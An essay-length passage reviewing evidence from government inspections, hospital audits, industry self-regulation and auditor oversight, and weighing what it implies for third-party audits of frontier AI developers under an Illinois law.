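Workplace safety inspections target injuries, which companies may not be causing deliberately. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces selected at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were not selected. After an inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval about 2% to 16%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8% to 40%). Both intervals are converted from a logarithmic scale. Inspected companies had no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

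Despite the paper's title, the comparison was only partly random. Officials chose the inspected workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the list they were drawn from, so they built a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. The US Department of Labor's review, which has the same title as the paper, therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

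The same researchers later studied a federal programme that did use a lottery, covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, they had published their main analysis plan in advance. In that analysis, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4% over about four years, and chance alone would produce a result like this about 7% of the time. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a 9% reduction over five years. Part of the difference may arise because 24% of workplaces in the comparison group were later inspected anyway, and the 4% figure does not correct for this. The lower figure deserves more weight than it usually gets, because researchers who fix their method in advance can't choose the one that gives the most impressive result.

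Inspectors in Gujarat found many violations but changed little. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly selected group of industrial plants. The sample had 960 plants, according to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such experiments. An early version of the paper reports that the plants selected for extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but that the programme had weaker effects on more consequential outcomes. The plants' compliance rose only slightly.

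The likely reason is that the extra inspectors went to the wrong plants. The experiment required the regulator to assign their visits at random. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those they expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Officials had poor information about which plants polluted most, so better monitoring could improve their choices further.

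Johnson and colleagues found something similar for workplace safety. Inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if they had visited the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit. Visiting those where it predicted the most injuries would have worked nearly as well. Random audits still have an advantage when they work by deterrence, as in Brazil, because every mayor knows an audit is possible. The choice of sites matters much more when inspections work mainly by finding and correcting hazards.

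### Hospital inspections

Hospital inspections are a useful comparison for AI audits because inspectors usually assess a complicated organisation against written standards, in the hope that meeting the standards will make patients safer. There is little evidence that it does. *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016), a systematic review published by Cochrane, screened 3,941 records and found only two eligible studies.

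One randomised trial covered 20 South African public hospitals, of which 18 remained in the final analysis. Hospitals in the inspection programme raised their average compliance with accreditation standards from 48% to 78% in about two years, while the comparison hospitals stayed at 43%. Eight separate indicators of quality, including patient satisfaction, sanitation and the completeness of medical records, barely changed, with a median effect of 2.4%.

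The hospitals may have learned to satisfy inspectors without improving care, but the study could also have missed early improvements. Researchers first measured the quality indicators about seven months after the initial compliance survey, and measured them again only nine months later. The compliance scores were not independent, since they came from surveyors employed or hired by the accreditation body. The programme also gave hospitals months of help with meeting the standards, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the inspections from the effect of that help. Flodgren and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

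The other study covered infection-control inspections at all of England's acute hospital trusts, which run its general hospitals. The inspections were meant to reduce infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists several antibiotics. Infections were already falling before the programme, and it did not measurably speed up the decline. The estimated effect after two years was 70 more infections per quarter, but the confidence interval ran from about 250 fewer to 391 more, so the inspections could have helped considerably or not at all.

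A later Norwegian study, *Effects of external inspections on sepsis detection and treatment* (Husabø, Nilsen and colleagues, 2020), had more encouraging results. It followed inspections of emergency departments at 24 hospitals that served 75% of the country's population. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quick treatment with antibiotics improves the chances of survival in severe cases. The researchers could not leave any hospital uninspected, so they randomised the order of the inspections and compared hospitals that had been inspected with those still waiting, an arrangement known as a stepped-wedge design.

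After the inspections, five of eleven measures of care improved by more than chance would readily explain. The odds that a patient received antibiotics within an hour rose by a factor of 2.16 (confidence interval 1.83 to 2.55). If half of patients had received them in time before, this would raise the share to about 68%. Staff also became more likely to measure blood lactate (a marker of severe illness) promptly and to observe patients properly. The inspectors collected the data and knew which patients had come before and after their visits, so the results may be biased.

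It is unclear whether the inspections saved lives. Among the study's 7,407 patients, the share who died within 30 days fell from 11.1% to 10.5%. The fall was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other illnesses, but not once they also adjusted for the year. Most of the patients came to hospital either before any inspections or after all of them, which made it hard to separate the effect of inspections from general progress in medicine. The estimate with all these adjustments is compatible with anything from a modest fall in the odds of death to a large rise.

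Husabø and colleagues suggest several reasons why these inspections improved care when earlier ones had not. The inspectors concentrated on one condition and on steps doctors already considered important. They showed each hospital how long its own patients had waited, published their reports, and held managers responsible for fixing the problems. They checked the patient records again after 8 and 14 months to see whether care had improved. Departments tended to get worse on only one measure, properly documenting patients' onward treatment when they left emergency care, which the inspectors had not emphasised.

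Norway was running a voluntary programme to improve sepsis care at the same time, and some of the hospitals joined. The researchers found that taking part did not significantly explain the improvements. Compulsory and voluntary schemes are rarely compared in the same organisations, but this comparison is weak evidence about which works better, because hospitals chose whether to join the voluntary one.

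### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

The programmes that worked differ from those that didn't in several ways, so it is hard to know how much each difference mattered. Most of the clearer successes had a target that someone could count, such as missing gravel, injuries or minutes until treatment. The Illinois audits will have such targets for only some of what they cover. If a developer promises in its framework to test for dangerous capabilities before each release, an auditor can compare the dates in the records. It is much harder to measure whether staff judged a model's autonomy correctly, or whether a developer "substantially complied" with a framework that leaves room for interpretation. The Illinois audits also have no equivalent of Olken's engineers, who measured the roads independently of both the village officials and the government's auditors.

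The strength of the Illinois law is that audits are certain. Like the villages in Olken's experiment, a large developer will know in advance that it will be audited, and the audits will repeat every year. The penalties look weaker. In Indonesia and Brazil, the officials who controlled the money risked public disgrace or their careers, whereas Illinois fines only the company, and the fines are small for a company of that size. Bad publicity and private lawsuits might add to the pressure. If the Brazilian results carry over, larger penalties or personal consequences for executives would probably change developers' behaviour more than additional audits with the same small fines.

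Targeting is in one respect easier for AI than for pollution, because Illinois can audit every large developer. But the auditor must still decide where to look inside a company that may have thousands of employees. Giving equal time to all ten subjects in a developer's framework could repeat the mistake made in Gujarat. The company's incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal models would help the auditor find weak points, although both are the developer's own account.

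Yearly audits could also provide the follow-up that seemed to help in Norway, as long as each auditor repeats the previous one's measurements. The Illinois Act makes this difficult, because the developer can hire a different auditor each year and change its framework between audits. The Act also lets the developer choose its auditor, whereas a public body sent the inspectors in all of the programmes that clearly worked.

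Even a well-designed audit might improve compliance without reducing risk. Earlier medical research had shown that faster antibiotics save lives in severe sepsis, yet the Norwegian inspectors still could not demonstrate a fall in deaths. AI auditors have no comparable research on how much a given safeguard lowers the risk of a catastrophe. They could track intermediate results, such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards, but a developer might then improve that number and neglect something else. In Illinois, a developer might well neglect the reporting of safety incidents, which the audit does not have to cover.

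The reason a developer falls short also matters. The Brazilian audits reduced corruption, which mayors could stop if they wanted to, but did not detectably reduce mismanagement. Like a corrupt mayor, a developer that skips a promised test to release a model sooner could choose to behave differently, and fear of exposure could lead it to do so. A developer that doesn't know how to make its model resist manipulation may need expert help more than a threat. The Norwegian inspections suggest that outsiders can also help with problems of competence, but their teams included senior doctors and dealt with a condition that doctors already knew how to treat well.

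## Does it help if insiders own the review?

Local ownership probably makes people more willing to act on an audit, but no experiment has isolated this effect. Studies of hospital inspections often link change to staff accepting the standards and trusting the inspectors. In trials of feedback to clinicians, however, having them help write the improvement plan made no detectable difference. In a factory experiment in Bangladesh, joint committees of workers and managers did much more when outside buyers enforced the law requiring the committees. When British companies were allowed to drop their financial audits, their choices changed what outsiders believed about them, but this doesn't show that the audits improved the companies.

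### From a finding to a change

The argument for ownership is that a finding changes nothing until somebody inside the organisation acts on it. Insiders must accept the standard, trust the data, know the cause of the problem, have the authority to fix it, and check afterwards whether the fix worked. Ownership should help most with the first three steps, where staff can dismiss a standard as irrelevant, dispute a measurement, or keep quiet about a cause that they know and the auditor doesn't.

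Much of the evidence for these steps comes from *Mediators of change in healthcare organisations subject to external assessment* (2020), in which Hovlid, Braut and colleagues systematically reviewed 95 studies of what happens inside healthcare organisations when outsiders inspect them. In surveys and interviews, staff wanted standards that dealt with patient care and suited local conditions. *Audit and feedback to reduce unwarranted clinical variation at scale*, a study of Australian hospitals, describes ownership of the audit's indicators and process as a key driver of change. Audits captured how a hospital actually worked more accurately when its respected senior clinicians took part. But audits by an outside institution were still productive where clinicians were not already reluctant to engage. Participation may therefore matter most where staff distrust the auditor.

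Whether staff trust the data depends partly on who collects it. Hovlid and colleagues found that staff had more confidence in inspectors who knew the service and communicated well. Inspectors who do the same job elsewhere, as in the nuclear industry's peer reviews, may find this easier. An engineer at an AI developer might dismiss a report by people who had never trained a model.

Insiders often already know the cause of a problem. Case studies in the review suggest that inspectors rarely find a problem that is new to everyone in the organisation, and that they mostly confirm known problems and bring them into the open so that people can deal with them. Inspections also prompted meetings between professions that had not previously discussed their work together, and staff reported understanding better how their tasks depended on each other.

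Knowing the cause of a failure is of little use to insiders who lack the authority or means to fix it. *Death audit is a fight* describes Ethiopian health workers who review the deaths of mothers and newborns. They generally knew why the babies had died, but lacked test strips, suitable antibiotics or beds in the labour ward. A junior doctor said the same problems had recurred for years, and many participants lost the motivation to take part. A safety team at an AI developer would be in a similar position if it agreed with an auditor that a model needed more testing but could not delay the release.

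*Undertaking clinical audit, with reference to a Prescribing Observatory for Mental Health* reports that British audits of psychiatric prescribing can take up to three years to produce national change, and that the change is generally modest. Some services improved faster and sustained their gains, helped by engaged teams and a local champion who promoted the audit. Services that stop after one round of audit limit what they can achieve.

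These studies are better evidence of what staff believe than of what causes change. None of the 95 tested the proposed steps in an experiment. Several found better results where staff were involved or leaders were committed, but they often measured results by how staff perceived quality. People who like a programme may both take part in it and rate it highly, even if patients notice no difference.

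### Easy targets

A less flattering explanation is that insiders use the control ownership gives them to protect themselves. A team that picks its own criteria can choose ones it already meets or can meet by rewriting a document. Its members would then accept the standard, trust the data, carry out every item in their plan and check that they had done so, without making anyone outside the team safer.

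The hospital studies show both behaviours. Most inspections begin with a self-assessment, in which the organisation reviews its own work before the inspectors arrive. Hovlid and colleagues cite four case studies in which the most substantial changes came during this phase, as supporters of ownership would expect. In another case, the changes before the visit were superficial, and staff concentrated on getting through the inspection. Staff in four further studies found the self-assessment confusing and time-consuming, and spent it finding and producing documents instead of reviewing their practice.

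Organisations can also make real changes that do little for patients, as the South African hospitals may have done. Inspectors often find faults in management systems, and managers respond with new guidelines or training that may never affect treatment. Staff described such changes in several of the review's interview and survey studies. *Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing* found no overall link between inspections of English general practices and the quality of their prescribing. Prescribing changed slightly after inspections, but the changes varied with the practice's rating and cancelled out overall.

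*Clinical audit as a catalyst for quality improvement in healthcare systems* gives some support to both accounts. It reports that clinicians who see an audit as bureaucratic or punitive are less likely to act on its recommendations. It also warns that divisions between departments can lead teams to put their own performance figures ahead of learning across the organisation.

One way to limit the problem is to have outsiders set the standard and insiders decide how to meet it. Illinois has done almost the reverse by letting developers write their own frameworks, which is where they are most tempted to set easy targets.

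A locally owned audit may also get fewer resources when staff are busy. Interviews in the review suggest that hospitals in several assessment programmes put their resources into the compulsory ones that publish results. If AI developers behave the same way, an internal review that their engineers value could lose staff to a statutory audit that those engineers don't value.

### What feedback to clinicians achieves

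The largest body of randomised evidence on these questions concerns "audit and feedback", in which someone measures clinicians' work against a standard and shows them the results. The latest Cochrane review of the subject, *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025), included 292 randomised studies, mostly of doctors. The most common targets were prescribing and test ordering.

Feedback typically had a small effect. Across 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback, the share of cases in which clinicians followed the desired practice rose by a median of 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ranged from no change to a gain of 8.6 points. The review's pooled average, which gives more weight to larger studies, was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), and Ivers and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as moderate. An earlier version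 of the review, with 140 trials, found a median gain of 4.3 points, according to *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions*.

Because the effects varied so much, the reviewers looked for features associated with larger gains. Gains were larger when feedback showed clinicians their own results instead of their team's, and when it compared them with top performers or a benchmark. Comparison with the average of all peers had no significant effect. Gains were also larger with interactive formats, an action plan, a local champion whom the clinician already knew, and "facilitation", which, according to *Exploring the content and delivery of feedback facilitation co-interventions*, could mean training in how to use feedback or set goals.

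The importance of a local champion fits the idea that ownership helps, but the closest thing to a direct test does not. In that analysis, having an action plan was linked to larger effects, but having clinicians help write it was not. Perhaps clinicians mainly needed specific advice and cared less about who wrote it. This is weak evidence against ownership because the analysis was exploratory and compared trials that differed in many other ways, so writing the plan together could still have a moderate benefit.

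Feedback also had larger effects where performance had been poor to begin with. A team that already follows a rule 95% of the time can improve by at most five percentage points, so insiders who choose to audit what they do well will learn and gain little. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, contrary to what the reviewers expected. Researchers may have used repetition on more stubborn problems, or clinicians may stop paying attention.

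A company differs greatly from an individual doctor, but the results suggest that auditors of AI developers could address each finding to the team responsible, attach specific advice, and compare the developer's practice with the best in the industry. That comparison will be difficult in Illinois, where developers' frameworks will differ.

### Safety committees that outsiders enforced

A law can require an organisation to let insiders help check it. In 2013 the collapse of the Rana Plaza building killed 1,134 garment workers in Bangladesh. The government then required factories with at least 50 workers to set up safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers. Each committee must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter, and recommend improvements. Factory owners strongly resisted the rule, which they saw as a step towards collective bargaining, and the government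 did little to enforce it.

*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) studied what happened when 29 multinational clothing buyers enforced labour law themselves. The buyers belonged to the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose members included Walmart and Target. A factory that did not comply with the Alliance's programmes could lose all of these buyers as customers, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories in about five and a half years.

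Boudreau randomly chose 41 of 84 factories to enter the enforcement programme immediately, while the other 43 waited until after the study. The Alliance gave four members of each committee two days of training. Each committee then wrote an action plan on the Alliance's template, which needed the Alliance's approval. For six months, each factory had to send evidence within days of each activity, and the Alliance checked it through calls, emails and visits. Boudreau's team measured the results separately by interviewing workers and managers, reading documents and inspecting the production floor.

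After about five months, compliance with the committee law was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the enforced factories, on an index of many measures. The overall gain was modest, but some parts were large. For example, 56% of the enforced committees had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. An index of safety conditions and awareness rose by about 0.15 standard deviations. Suggestive evidence from the 62 factories with usable records shows about 15% fewer visits to the on-site clinic. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, perhaps by chance or because workers became more willing to report minor accidents. Boudreau found no sign that factories had cut wages or jobs to pay for the improvements.

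Three to four months after the intensive enforcement ended, the gain in compliance remained. The estimated safety gain had shrunk to 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, but the study was too small to establish that the gain had really faded.

We can learn more about enforcement than about ownership from this experiment. All but one of the factories already had a committee at the start, at least on paper, so Boudreau measured what outside pressure adds to an existing committee. Measuring what a committee adds to outside pressure would have required another group of factories, in which the buyers enforced the same safety standards without a committee. The comparison factories do show that a committee can exist for months without doing its main job. Committee members had legal duties and worked in the factory every day, unlike the villagers Olken's team invited to meetings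 about road projects, but most still needed outside pressure to do that job.

It's also unclear how much the workers came to own the process. The enforced committees met about 54% more often, and their minutes referred more to decisions and action. But their worker representatives did not report participating more in meetings, and workers in general did not report that the committees had gained authority over safety policy. Boudreau concludes that the best-supported explanation for the gains is a better flow of information between workers and managers. The training and the action plan did not seem to account for them.

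The factory's own management made a large difference. Boudreau divided the factories by how often managers had met workers to discuss production before the programme began. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the half with more frequent meetings, but by only 0.08 in the other half. Safety followed the same pattern, though that difference could be due to chance. In the poorly managed factories, the index of job satisfaction and well-being fell in the first months. Boudreau suggests that workers there may have learned that their employer was unwilling or unable to cooperate with them. Similarly, a law that requires an AI developer to put someone in charge of safety can't easily make the other managers listen to that person.

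### What choosing an audit reveals

Ownership might also matter because outsiders can learn something about a company from it. A change in British law made it possible to test this. *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) covers 5,139 small private companies that were required to have an annual audit until 2003 but could choose whether to have one in 2004. That year, 3,440 of them (67%) kept the audit and 1,699 dropped it.

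The companies that kept the audit once it became voluntary got better credit ratings, as Lennox explains in *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an article for Singapore's accountancy institute (ISCA). The improvement remained after the researchers allowed for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. Auditors had checked these companies' accounts in both years, so the audit itself can't explain the improvement. The ratings probably improved because raters now knew that these companies wanted an audit.

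Suppose, for example, that 10% of all companies have unreliable accounts, with a rate of 5% among those that would choose an audit and 20% among those that wouldn't. While audits are mandatory, a lender can't tell the two groups apart and has to assume a 10% risk for each company. Once audits are voluntary, the lender can assume 5% for companies that keep the audit and 20% for those that drop it, so ratings would change even if no company had changed its bookkeeping.

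Ratings fell at the companies that dropped their audits. Raters may have taken the decision as a bad sign, and they also had less assurance that the accounts were correct, either of which could have lowered ratings. Subtracting one group's change from the other's would not separate these effects, because a bad signal may differ in size from a good one. Neither change is evidence of whether audits made the accounts more accurate, since a credit rating measures what outsiders think.

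The companies also differed in what they spent while audits were still compulsory. In 2003, those that would later drop the audit paid an average of £4,270 for it, while those that would keep it paid £5,680. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for company size and the choice of audit firm. Lennox infers that the reluctant companies had been minimising what they spent. A lower fee doesn't prove that an audit was less thorough, but it suggests that companies that don't want an audit may buy only the minimum the law requires. Illinois could face the same problem with a reluctant AI developer.

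### Why outsiders need more than ownership

An AI developer that invites a review may be sending the same kind of signal as British companies that kept their audits. The signal is informative only if careless developers are less likely to volunteer and outsiders can see who declined. Neither condition is guaranteed, because a careless developer could invite a narrow review on terms that protect it from embarrassment, or withdraw unnoticed, as METR's pilot allowed.

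The Illinois law will require every large developer to hire an auditor, so hiring one will be a weaker signal. A developer could still stand out by going beyond the law, for instance by giving the auditor greater access or asking it to judge whether the developer's framework is strict enough. Outsiders would then learn something from that choice and more from the audit itself.

Even if insiders sincerely owned the review, an independent check would still be needed, because outsiders can't easily tell sincere ownership from good paperwork. Boudreau's team visited 36 factories where the enforcement programme was under way and found that 13 of their committees had not carried out a risk assessment, though the Alliance had recorded that all 13 had. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance's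 records were wrong for more than a third of the factories even though it demanded prompt evidence, could visit without notice, and had far more power over them than the public has over an AI developer.

Ownership therefore seems most useful for the parts of an audit where insiders know more than outsiders, such as finding the cause of a problem and choosing a workable fix. It may explain why one hospital acts on a finding that another ignores, although the Bangladeshi results suggest that enforcement and competent management matter at least as much. Ownership gives outsiders no assurance that the target was worth meeting or that anyone met it, so they need someone the insiders don't control to check both.

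## What do a regulator's backing and cooperation add?

Organisations that cooperate with a regulator tend to change more when the regulator can punish them. American chemical companies that promised one another to pollute less, with no penalty for failing, improved no faster than companies outside the scheme. The nuclear industry's peer reviews, backed by a regulator that could close a plant, have a much better reputation. In American policing, deaths caused by officers fell where a court-appointed monitor oversaw reforms, and rose where the federal government only sent a letter of advice. But threats can also do harm. Industrial plants that promised to police themselves were less likely to keep the promise if they made it under an explicit threat. Researchers did not assign any of these arrangements at random, so this evidence is weaker than that from the experiments on Indonesian roads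 and Bangladeshi factories.

### Persuasion first, penalties later

Responsive regulation is the best-known theory of how regulators should combine help with punishment. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite observed that American business regulation was often ineffective, although its tone was more adversarial than that of regulation in other countries. They recommended combining persuasion with sanctions, usually starting with persuasion.

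*Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, which regulators use most, officials explain what a rule is for and try to persuade the company to comply. The next steps are warning letters and civil penalties, and at the top are criminal penalties and the loss of a licence. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, says officials should move up the pyramid when a company makes no genuine effort, and back down once it cooperates. Throughout, they should give reasons for their disapproval and listen to the company's objections.

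Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that regulators get more cooperation at the base of the enforcement pyramid, where they rely on persuasion, when they show that they can escalate. Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $10 million, and the heaviest penalty for leaving it out is a $1 million fine. Persuasion will then work only on a company that was willing to spend the money anyway. If the regulator could also suspend the company's licence, at a cost of $500 million, a company that saw even a 5% chance of suspension would expect to lose $25 million by refusing. It would have good reason to cooperate at the first visit, and the regulator might never have to suspend anyone.

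Managers also have to believe the threat. A regulator that can only close a plant will rarely do so over one overdue test, and managers know that. The middle steps matter because officials can take them without causing a crisis. Regulators also need the money and skill to take the top step, and Braithwaite (2005) concedes in *Responsive regulation and developing economics* that "big sticks are expensive" and demand a lot of the state. An AI regulator with only a few technical staff would struggle to prove that a developer deserved the severest penalty, so it might not get much cooperation at the first step either.

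A common objection to cooperation is that it can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials who meet the same managers for years and rely on them for information may start to see problems as the managers do. They could then keep choosing persuasion long after it has stopped working. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a patient regulator and a captured one both hold private talks and impose few penalties.

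Ayres and Braithwaite's reply is to give public interest groups power in the regulatory process. Such a group would see what the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and be able to go to court itself if the regulator will not. A company would then have to win over two organisations instead of one. This would help, but somebody has to choose the group and pay for its expertise, and the company can try to win it over too. The arrangement would also be hard to set up for AI developers, because they guard their technical secrets closely. Under Illinois's new law, a public interest group could not sue, because only the Attorney General can.

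### Two industries that policed themselves

The American chemical industry built a large self-regulation scheme with no sanctions to enforce it. In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied whether it reduced pollution.

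Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to run certain programmes and employ certain specialists, but each company set its own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less office paper. Every year each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

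King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996, using a government database to which factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. When the programme began, its members were dirtier than comparable companies outside it. The whole industry then cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but members improved more slowly than non-members. Members kept to about their pre-1990 pace, while the rest of the industry sped up.

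The evidence is too weak to conclude that the programme made its members worse. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero, though this test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox are more confident that membership did not speed up improvement. They also suggest that the programme may have helped mainly among companies that had not joined, by drawing attention to them.

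Economists would expect a scheme like this to attract companies with something to hide. Membership made clean and dirty companies look alike, and after an accident it let a company show that it had followed accepted practice. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so companies also had a reason to leave the hard work to others. The chemical industry seems to have accepted part of this criticism. Basta reports in the trade magazine Chemical Processing that Responsible Care later made compliance and auditing mandatory.

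The nuclear industry had a similar problem with its shared reputation after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which companies criticise one another's plants and share what they know about safety. INPO sets performance objectives and sends teams to evaluate each plant against them. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits this system with surprising success in transforming nuclear safety.

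INPO could escalate because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown its assessment to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A plant manager who ignored colleagues' criticism therefore risked intervention by officials who could shut down the plant.

This comparison can't isolate what the regulator contributed. King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry also had far fewer companies, and that regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety had less to fear from cheaper rivals. Rees's evidence is a case study without a comparison group, and the shock of Three Mile Island might have made plants safer even without INPO. Still, Rees's case study and the statistical study of Responsible Care both suggest that a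 regulator's backing helps, and King and Lenox suggest that effective self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders".

Officials reached a similar view when they considered copying INPO for the oil industry. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill, said that any new industry body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The commission's final report called for both better government oversight and a fundamental change in the industry's safety culture. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission wanted both because a government body could never match the industry's technical knowledge, while oil companies, like nuclear ones, could not operate without the government's permission.

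Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few and share a reputation, because one company's disaster could lead governments to restrict them all. But they compete hard and need no licence for most of their work, which makes them more like chemical companies. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum might also have trouble punishing its members. King and Lenox explain that antitrust rules, which stop competitors from colluding, often restrict the penalties a trade association can impose. If a peer review found serious faults at a developer, its competitors would probably need a regulator to act on the findings.

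### Watching and warning

A company can promise a regulator, instead of its competitors, that it will police itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has an Audit Policy that reduces or waives some penalties for companies that look for, report and fix their own violations. Participants also commit to keep monitoring themselves, so researchers can use the programme to study which companies keep such a promise.

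Short and Toffel (2010) studied this question at hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of violations. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* draws the lesson for regulators that watching companies is more effective than warning them.

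There are at least two possible explanations for the poor results under threat. A threat gives every company a reason to sign, including those that don't intend to do the work, so promises made under threat may come from less committed companies. Alternatively, a threat might weaken the motivation of managers who would otherwise have felt responsible for the result. The study's comparison can't fully separate these two explanations.

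This finding can be reconciled with responsive regulation, in which the threat of punishment makes companies cooperate, because every facility in the study already faced penalties under the Clean Air Act. The study compared promises made under a specific threat with promises made under only the law's general threat. Its results therefore fit a regulator that visits often, starts politely and penalizes only companies that fail to improve, but they don't support relying on goodwill alone.

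Surveillance also affects which facilities report their own violations. In an earlier paper on the same programme, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to do so if regulators had recently scrutinised them. Some reports that look voluntary may therefore be due in large part to a recent inspection.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, the same researchers, Toffel and Short (2008), then tested whether reporting one's own violations predicts better behaviour. They matched facilities that had reported violations with others that had not, in the same industry and with identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. The full sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had reported themselves. They counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, at the facilities that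 had to disclose them.

After reporting themselves, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Almost all of the improvement came from facilities with clean recent records, where releases fell by 23%. At facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action, releases fell by 7%, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups is also uncertain, since chance alone would produce one this large about 6% of the time.

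Regulators seem to have given self-reports more weight when they came from facilities with clean records. They inspected those facilities 23% less often after a report, but did not noticeably relax their scrutiny of the rest. In the published version of the paper, Toffel and Short (2011) report that self-reporting companies also complied better with the law, and conclude that the lighter treatment was justified. Some caution is still reasonable, because companies supplied the data on accidental releases themselves, and the matching could not account for differences that regulators had not recorded, such as a new and more careful manager.

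For AI, this suggests that a regulator should welcome developers' self-reports but should not reduce its checks too soon. A record of clean inspections made self-reports informative in the American data, and no frontier developer has such a record yet. Until several rounds of audits have taken place, a developer that reports many faults might be unusually honest or unusually careless.

### Who inspects the auditors?

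A regulator can also back an audit by checking the auditor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Many of those companies are foreign and have foreign auditors, and some foreign governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. As a result, only some of the companies that sell shares in the same market, under the same American rules, have had auditors who faced inspection.

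Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used this difference and found that auditors open to inspection did better work. They more often warned that a company might not survive and reported more weaknesses in companies' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The first two results are ambiguous on their own, since auditors who fear inspection might issue too many warnings to protect themselves. The third is harder to explain that way, because it concerns what the audited companies did.

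Countries that admit American inspectors may differ from those that refuse, for instance by having stricter courts. *Audit regulation and cost of equity capital* partly addresses this problem by using the different dates on which governments began to allow inspections. Once the PCAOB could inspect their auditors, foreign companies could raise money from shareholders more cheaply, relative to companies whose auditors it still could not inspect. The effect was smaller for companies that already had good internal governance, perhaps because their investors had less need of the extra check. Analysts' forecasts were also better where the PCAOB had access.

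*Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?*, a study of the firms that audit the foreign parts of American multinationals, cites two papers that found PCAOB inspections increased investors' confidence in financial reports. Investors could be wrong, but their confidence rose in the same circumstances in which Lamoreaux found better audits.

These studies measured how inspection affected auditors hired by the companies they audited. AI developers in Illinois will also hire their own auditors, but no public body will inspect those auditors. California's planned register comes closer to public inspection, but the state would still have to re-examine finished audits, as the PCAOB does. That requires access to the developer's evidence as well as the auditor's report.

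### Police departments under a court's eye

American police reform offers the closest comparison between strong and weak outside pressure on the same kind of organisation. Since 1994 the US Department of Justice has been able to investigate police departments for a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. Walker (2022), in *The Justice Department's Pattern-or-Practice Police Reform Program, 1994–2017*, counts 69 investigations, which led to 40 formal settlements. Half were consent decrees, which a federal judge enforces, and half were memoranda, which no judge enforces. In other cases the department sent a technical assistance letter, which recommends changes that the police are free to ignore.

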